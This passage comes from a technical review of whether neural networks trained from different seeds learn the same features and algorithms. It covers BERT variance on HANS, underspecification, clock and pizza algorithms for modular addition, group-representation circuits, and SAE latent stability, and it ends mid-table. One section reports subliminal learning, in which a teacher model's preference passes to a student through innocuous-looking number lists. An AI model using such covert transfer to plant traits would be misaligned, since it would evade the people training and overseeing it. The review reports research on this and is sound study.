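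On new pairs from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. They also tended to make mistakes on the same pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, 6,526 were answered correctly by all 100 copies and 526 were answered incorrectly by all 100.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies HANS, a test that exposes three shortcuts. The word-overlap shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This works for "The authors were supported by the tourists", which implies "The tourists supported the authors", but not for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The other two shortcuts are to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it, or any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

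All the copies scored at least 93% on each group of pairs where a shortcut gives the right answer. The table shows their accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%, and a model that always used the shortcut would score 0%.

| Pairs where the shortcut fails | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, all pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Word overlap, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
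| Word overlap, prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Word overlap, relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Word overlap, passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Unbroken run of words | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Complete grammatical unit | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The copies shared some weaknesses, such as difficulty with passives. The seed strongly affected how much each copy relied on the shortcut, but even the best overall result for word overlap was close to guessing, so the experiment doesn't separate copies that learned grammar from copies that didn't.

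All the copies started from the same BERT weights, and fine-tuning may have led them to rely on different features that BERT already had, so the spread is not evidence that they contained different features. McCoy and colleagues think that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so small random differences decide which one a copy reaches. To reduce the spread, they suggest using models with stronger built-in preferences, or training data that covers more grammatical constructions.

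### Underspecification in applied systems

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in several applied systems. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

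Underspecification causes faults that vary from copy to copy, which distinguishes it from the problem of misleading training data. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier came to rely on the marks. Copies trained on those photographs would be expected to share the fault.

One of the systems detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. They tested the copies on 3,712 standard images and on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies predicted probabilities about equally reliably on each of the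 four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

In a similar test of a system for skin conditions, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. Sampling noise could explain most of this variation, except perhaps in one type (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues describe the result as exploratory.

They also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. To measure gender stereotypes, they calculated the correlation between how strongly each model associated an occupation with women and the share of that occupation's workers who are women. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 and depended partly on the pretraining seed. The pretraining seed also affected results on tests like HANS, as McCoy and colleagues had suspected.

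### Low-loss paths between copies with the same strategy

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined where McCoy and colleagues' copies lie in the space of weights. They took two copies with weights θ_A and θ_B and measured the loss of the blended models on the straight line between them. The barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the corresponding average of the two copies' losses:

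$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\Big]$$

For example, if both copies have a loss of 0.5 and the midpoint has a loss of 0.8, the barrier is at least 0.3.

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five copies that did best on HANS's word-overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Low-loss paths connected the copies within each group, but there were barriers between the two groups. When they sorted the full set by a related measure, they found two clusters. Copies in the larger cluster tended to use shortcuts that require some grammatical structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, so the barriers revealed the difference in strategy without HANS's unusual sentences.

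Models trained to recognise duplicate questions on Quora also formed two clusters, which differed in how well they handled changes in word order. Most models near the centre of a cluster moved closer to that centre as training continued, so longer training probably would not have changed their strategy.

These results cover only straight paths, and earlier studies found that curved low-loss paths generally connect trained networks. Reordering units might also remove a barrier. Juneja and colleagues tried the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues and found no better ordering, though they acknowledge that one may exist. The clusters also differed in ordinary accuracy, so they may differ in more than strategy.

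### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a preference through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. The standard experiment, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, has four steps:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
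2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. The student starts as a copy of the same model as the teacher.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In many cases, the student names owls much more often than it did before. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student with the same starting weights as its teacher moves towards the teacher when it learns from the teacher's outputs, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

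Some later experiments had the same result. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between an OLMo model and a Qwen model and found no transfer. For instance, Qwen chose cats 1.2% of the time after training on numbers from an OLMo that preferred cats, compared with 2.0% before. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions got better at counting letters if it was the same model as the teacher. A student from another base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

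"The same model" usually means the same starting weights and the same pretraining. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the two using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted a student as a success if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference for that animal.

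| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
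| OLMo, different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred more often than chance in every condition, so it doesn't require shared starting weights. Shared starting weights aren't enough for strong transfer either, because changing only the data order cut the median gain in Pythia from 35.3 points to 6.0. In OLMo, shared starting weights gave no advantage over shared training text. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia often required so much training that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text.

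Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and same-model pairs then had no consistent advantage. But these probabilities include those of animal names, so they can reveal the teacher's preference directly. In a version of the test that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the animal names left almost no transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

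Transfer also depends on the fine-tuning method. Many of these studies use LoRA, which trains a small addition to each weight matrix instead of the whole matrix. The addition's rank limits how many directions it can use. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Untrained students mentioned wolves in 8.9% of their answers.

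Feng and colleagues dispute the first finding. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks gave the strongest transfer. Training all the weights also worked but needed far more data. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so the effect isn't unique to LoRA.

These experiments are evidence that models differ in detail even when they share many features. One proposed explanation is that making "owl" more probable also makes certain unrelated tokens more probable. If every model learned the same links between animals and numbers, the number lists should work almost as well between different models as within the same model.

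### Fractured and unified representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses networks that each draw a single picture to show how differently two networks with identical outputs can be organised. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and returns the pixel's colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. Each hidden unit's activations can also be displayed as a picture.

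One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose the images they liked while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues trained another network to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the usual training method. In the Picbreeder network, units often corresponded to recognisable parts of the image, and changing a weight could produce a meaningful variation. In the other network, the units formed a disorganised patchwork, and changing a weight tended to distort the picture.

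Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces interfere with other behaviour. An image generator with this problem might be unable to change a person's hair colour without changing the foliage behind them. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same problem, but did not test this.

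The comparison is strong evidence that the same outputs don't guarantee the same features or circuits. It is weaker evidence about separately trained copies of an ordinary network, because one side came from gradient descent and the other from evolution guided by people. Two networks trained by gradient descent could both be fractured and still resemble each other.

Replies to Kumar and colleagues have concentrated on what causes the fracturing. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. This suggests that the fracturing depends on the architecture as well as the training method. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images. The resulting skull network was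 much less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but its parts did not correspond neatly to features such as the mouth or eyes.

### Whether size and data narrow the spread

On ordinary text, larger models do seem to become more alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions quickly became more similar early in training and then moved apart. They slowly came together again in larger models, but not in smaller ones. Agreement was more reliable for common words and function words than for rare words and content words.

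The benefit of size is less clear for fine-tuning or unfamiliar inputs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 2.24 percentage points for the larger model and 0.80 for the smaller one. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of a standard image classifier with copies of a larger one pretrained on far more pictures. On heavily pixelated pictures, the standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 2.4 points for the standard model and 0.8 for the larger one. On pictures with altered contrast, it was 0.8 for the standard model and 1.9 for the larger one. Copies of the larger model also shared their pretraining, which should have made them more alike.

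More fine-tuning data may stabilise ordinary test scores without producing a single strategy. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that accuracy varied greatly between five seeds on some language tasks but hardly at all on the Quora questions, perhaps because that dataset is large or the task is simple. Yet Juneja and colleagues found two clusters with different strategies on this same task.

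Copies of newer systems can also differ widely. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a language model to transcribe speech six times, with a different random seed each time. On recordings like those in the training data, the copies' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. A copy's error rate on the first set of recordings did not predict its error rate on Common Voice.

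## Modular addition and whether networks find the same algorithm

Nobody fully understands how any of the 100 copies of BERT worked. Researchers study whether networks share an algorithm by using tasks simple enough that they can analyse the whole network. The standard task is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by a fixed number *n*. A 12-hour clock works this way with *n* = 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

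There are only *n*² possible input pairs, so researchers can check all of them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for *n* = 113. It quickly memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%, which shows that it had learned a general method. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

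### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. With *n* = 12, each number is 30° further round than the last, so 3 is at 90° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 240°, the position of 8.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which it has to multiply to find the new position:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y,\qquad \sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$$

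For 90° and 150°, this gives −0.5 and −0.87, the coordinates of 8. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a logit that depends on its distance from this point:

$$\text{logit}(c)=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

The frequency *k* is the number of times the sequence from 0 to *n* − 1 goes round the circle. With *n* = 12 and *k* = 1, the answer 8 has a logit of 1, and its neighbours 7 and 9 have 0.87. With *n* = 113, the closest wrong answers would have 0.998, so a single circle would hardly favour the right one. The network therefore adds the logits from several circles with different frequencies. Wrong answers that are close to the right one on one circle are usually further away on another.

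The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with this sum reduced the test loss. Removing the five frequencies from the network cut its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm needs a component that can multiply. Attention can do this because it scales the information from each token by a weight that depends on the tokens. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights were constant, using *n* = 59. Constant attention can only average the two inputs, but the transformer that used it still learned the task.

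The average of 3 and 5 on the 12-hour circle is the midpoint of the straight line between them. It lies inside the circle at 120°, half the 240° angle of the answer, 8. On the clock, 9 and 11 also add up to 8, but their midpoint is on the opposite side, at 300°. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the disc a midpoint is in. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm.

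To treat opposite sides of the disc alike, the network doubles the angle, since 120° and 300° both become 240°. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and units that replace negative values with zero can easily compute absolute values. The resulting logit has an extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre:

$$\text{logit}(c)=\big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

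The table applies both formulas to four pairs that add up to 8.

| Pair | Angle of midpoint | Logit of 8, clock | Logit of 8, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 120° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 and 11 | 300° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | none | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails for 1 and 7 because they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. With an odd *n*, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. A network can compensate by using more circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one may be close together on another.

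### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used two main measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. The responses should be the same under the pizza algorithm, because it uses only the average of the two vectors. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, relative to its variation over all pairs. It should be low for pizza networks, whose logits depend on that difference.

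| Test | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They also reduced each network to one circle at a time. The constant-attention network then failed at particular values of *a* − *b*, but the standard network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*. For the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

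Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers with attention between the two extremes. As attention became less constant, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks switched at higher levels of attention, perhaps because width strengthens the other layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks near the boundary may use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

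Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later work.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues also did not explain how the feed-forward layer doubles the angle in the pizza algorithm. They only confirmed that it does, by checking the layer's output for every input.

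### One family of algorithms for many groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five items, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on seven groups, including modular addition, the symmetries of polygons, and shuffles of five and six items.

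They proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It relies on what mathematicians also call a representation, which here means a way of assigning a matrix ρ(*g*) to every element *g* so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network does the following:

1. It converts the inputs *a* and *b* into the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(*ab*), the matrix for the combined element.
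3. It gives each possible answer *c* a logit equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the element that undoes *c*. The trace is largest when *c* = *ab*, because the two matrices then cancel.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The clock algorithm is therefore a special case, and each frequency is a separate representation.

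Shuffles of five items have six basic representations besides the trivial one. The simplest, the sign representation, assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices that describe how the items move. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only the part of the logits they explained reduced the loss by 70%.

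All the networks appeared to use this family of algorithms, but they differed in which representations they learned and how many. Over 50 seeds, networks trained on shuffles of five items most often learned the sign and standard representations. Three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never did. The sign representation consistently came first, but the rest did not follow a strict order of size. Networks often learned five-dimensional representations when four dimensions would have been enough, although the researchers had expected them to prefer simpler ones.

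Chughtai and colleagues use these results to distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that common principles underlie what models learn, but that each model implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues consider their results compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

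Shuffles provide better evidence against strong universality than modular addition does. In modular addition, when *n* is prime, all frequencies are equivalent up to a relabelling of the numbers. For example, doubling every number turns a circle of frequency 1 into one of frequency 2 and leaves every sum correct. Two networks with different frequencies may therefore differ as trivially as two networks with their units in a different order. Networks trained on shuffles can use representations of different dimensions, and no relabelling can turn a four-dimensional representation into a five-dimensional one.

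### The rival account based on cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup for shuffles of five and six items in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but concluded that the networks used a different algorithm. They found that the input to almost every unit took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, a class of shuffles that share some property, such as moving the item in place 5 to place 1.

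In one of their examples, a unit helps determine whether two shuffles together move the item in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves the item in place 5 to some place *i*, and the second moves the item in some place *j* to place 1, so the combined shuffle has this property only if *i* = *j*. The unit receives 2*i* − 6 from the first shuffle and 6 − 2*j* from the second, so its total input is zero exactly when *i* = *j*. The unit also outputs zero for negative totals, so the network needs other units with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any shuffle.

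This account involves no matrix multiplication. But the example is mathematically compatible with the standard representation, because the unit's inputs are weighted sums of entries in that representation's matrices, so the same activations can support both descriptions. The accounts differ mainly about the middle step, where the evidence for matrix multiplication is also least direct. In the units that Chughtai and colleagues assigned to the standard representation, terms for the combined shuffle explained only 11.3% of the variance. However, removing those terms ruined the network's performance, while removing the others had no effect.

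*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) tries to reconcile the accounts. The circuit it describes uses sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. If a unit's input depends only on where a shuffle sends one of these vectors, then all shuffles that send the vector to the same place give the unit the same input. Those shuffles form a coset, so a unit built from representation matrices can look like a coset detector. The paper also uses compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a level of accuracy with less computation than testing every input.

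Stander and colleagues point out that two teams studied the same small networks on a well-understood problem and reached different conclusions, and that it took considerable effort to find out why. When researchers report that two networks use different algorithms, the difference may therefore be between their explanations rather than between the networks.

### Clock and pizza networks with the same geometry

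McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split exactly like this, but units can respond to numbers at roughly equal intervals. In one pizza network, units with frequency 15 responded to numbers about 59/15 ≈ 3.93 apart. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the frequencies together leave one candidate.

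In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues backed their claim that the two kinds of transformer share an algorithm with a theorem about the surfaces, or manifolds, that the activations form. The theorem assumes that the network uses one table of vectors for both inputs, and that the input to each first-layer unit has a simple form:

$$N(a,b)=\cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R),\qquad \theta_a=\frac{2\pi fa}{n}$$

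Here *f* is the unit's frequency, and the phases φ*ᴸ* and φ*ᴿ* set where its response to each number peaks. The phases must have the same distribution for both inputs and vary enough between units. If each unit has the same phase φ for both inputs, then

$$N(a,b)=(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

The two brackets don't depend on the unit, and they are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. Units with the same frequency therefore receive different mixtures of the same two numbers, and their inputs form a disc. If the phases for *a* and *b* are independent, the units mix four numbers instead, and their inputs form a torus. Under these conditions, the first layer can't receive the circle that the clock algorithm requires.

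The researchers give three kinds of evidence that trained transformers have the disc:

- In the clock network that they downloaded, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to a group of units with the same frequency.
- They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair (*a*, *b*) activated each unit most. A unit with equal phases peaks where *a* = *b*, and units in both kinds of transformer mostly peaked near there. On a measure of the difference between two distributions, the transformers were 0.03 apart. They were 0.17 and 0.20 from a design that puts the two vectors side by side, which learns the torus.
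- In further networks with one to three layers, they counted connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in the activations. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a hollow. The first layers of both transformers mostly had a disc, and later layers had a disc or a circle.

This is good evidence that the first layers are much more alike than the names clock and pizza imply, but weaker evidence that the networks use the same algorithm. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity over all combinations of inputs and answers, it still differed strongly between the transformers (0.78 on the same kind of scale), although neither it nor distance irrelevance could classify every network. They also found a few units in the standard transformer that responded partly to the sum *a* + *b* itself, as the clock algorithm would require.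 They describe the standard transformer's attention as a weak extra source of non-linearity, so the designs may differ only in degree.

The result of Zhong and colleagues' single-circle test is also hard to explain if both networks rely on the disc alone. The disc loses information about nearly opposite pairs, but the standard network's accuracy on one circle didn't depend on how far apart the numbers were. The theorem also covers only units of the simple form, and it isn't clear how many of the networks without circular embeddings have such units.

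### The level of description

Whether these networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that pairs of numbers on a circle form a torus, while the answers form a circle, so modular addition maps a torus to a circle. They suggest that all the designs they studied compute this map, but through different intermediate shapes. At this level of description the networks use the same algorithm, but that is little evidence for universality, because the task itself would lead almost any network that solves it with circular embeddings to compute this map.

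They also suggest a version of universality in which networks learn either the same manifold or linear projections of it. The disc is a projection of the torus, so the two would count as the same. But a projection can discard information. On the 12-hour circle, this one sends the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) to the same point, although their answers are 8 and 10. Treating the disc and the torus as equivalent would hide why a disc network makes errors when it has only one circle.

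Describing networks in too much detail creates the opposite problem, because some of the differences may only reflect how researchers label the inputs. For example, earlier studies found that networks trained on modular multiplication used every frequency, while those trained on addition used only a few, which suggested a different algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the difference to how those studies ordered the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained and the network's method reduced to addition.

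A level of description is useful if it predicts what happens when researchers change the network. By that standard, the clock and pizza descriptions still capture a difference, because they predicted which network would fail on one circle. For some purposes, the distinction may also be a matter of convention. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which adapts the task to study generalisation across languages, still describes the standard transformer as using the clock algorithm.

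Weak universality has more support than strong universality on these tasks, but most of the evidence comes from networks trained only on them. A pretrained language model may solve the same problem differently. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 mechanism to add ordinary numbers, months and weekdays.

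## Sparse autoencoder features across seeds and models

Researchers can't analyse language models as completely as networks trained on modular addition, so they often compare the models' SAE latents instead. These latents depend partly on the SAE's own random seed, so researchers have to separate differences between the SAEs from differences between the models.

### Retraining an SAE on the same model

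Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed for the SAEs' starting weights. Each latent has two vectors. Its decoder direction **d**ᵢ is what it adds to the reconstruction, and its encoder direction **w**ᵢ determines when it is active. In the simplest design, with a constant *c*ᵢ, the activation is

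$$f_i(\mathbf{x})=\max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+c_i)$$

Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs in four steps:

1. They calculated the cosine between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other.
2. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine.
3. They repeated both steps with the encoder directions.
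4. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 lets matched directions differ by up to about 46°, but it is far above chance, since random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.03. The counterparts of most latents were either close or nearly unrelated, so the result depends less on the exact threshold than the unit-matching results for GPT-2 do.

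Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Allowing several latents in one SAE to match the same latent in the other made almost no difference. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, an average of about 35% of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

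Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the latent was active. The Supreme Court latent scored 0.87, well above the average of 0.72. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable latents that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

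They also report that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Studies that match latents within this collection may therefore find more agreement than they would among independently trained SAEs.

### ReLU and TopK SAEs

The type of SAE strongly affects these figures. A ReLU SAE uses the activation formula above and keeps its latents sparse with an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the sum of their activations. A TopK SAE instead keeps the *k* largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of latents recurred across seeds on GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs.

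Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on layer 7 of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each latent, they calculated the share of other seeds that produced a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. They called a latent stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if at most 5%. All the SAEs in the table have 16,384 latents.

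| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents per token reconstructs the activations about as well as the TopK SAE with 32. It is also more stable, though it uses almost three times as many latents. So the higher stability of ReLU SAEs isn't just a result of poorer reconstruction.

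These shares are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because this test ignores the encoder directions. More training reduces instability but doesn't eliminate it. In the TopK setting with 64 active latents, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs in that setting to find out what distinguishes stable from unstable latents. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To allow for this, they switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Switching off the stable latents still worsened the reconstruction much more, as well as GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of the descriptions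 of stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or broad groups of meanings.

The unstable latents still capture some of the model's structure. Different SAEs may find the same subspace but divide it into different directions. Suppose a model represents the months in order, evenly spaced around a circle in a plane. One SAE learns three latents for this plane, which point towards January, May and September. Another learns three for the same plane, which point towards March, July and November.

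| Month | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| January (0°) | 1 × January | 1 × March + 1 × November |
| February (30°) | 1.15 × January + 0.58 × May | 1.15 × March + 0.58 × November |
| March (60°) | 1 × January + 1 × May | 1 × March |

Both SAEs reconstruct every month exactly. If all months are equally common, the two are also equally sparse on average, so training favors neither. The closest directions in the two SAEs are 60° apart, a cosine of 0.5. By the usual threshold, the SAEs share none of these latents, even though their latents span the same plane.

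Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in one plane, and made each activation vector the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 features outside the plane almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

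In GPT-2, the unstable latents in different SAEs also covered roughly the same subspace. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on the others. But the subspace is much larger than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that it has about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable latents. It could consist of many small regions like the circle of months, but the measurements don't show this, and the researchers acknowledge that some unstable latents may have another cause.

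These results fit a moderate form of feature universality. The SAEs share most of what matters for reconstruction, but an individual latent may be one of several equally good ways to describe part of the space. The uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries assumes that such cases do not occur.

### More data and larger dictionaries

An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its latents become reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was generally very close to the reference with 25 or 50 million tokens. The table shows the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion on Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens.

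| SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
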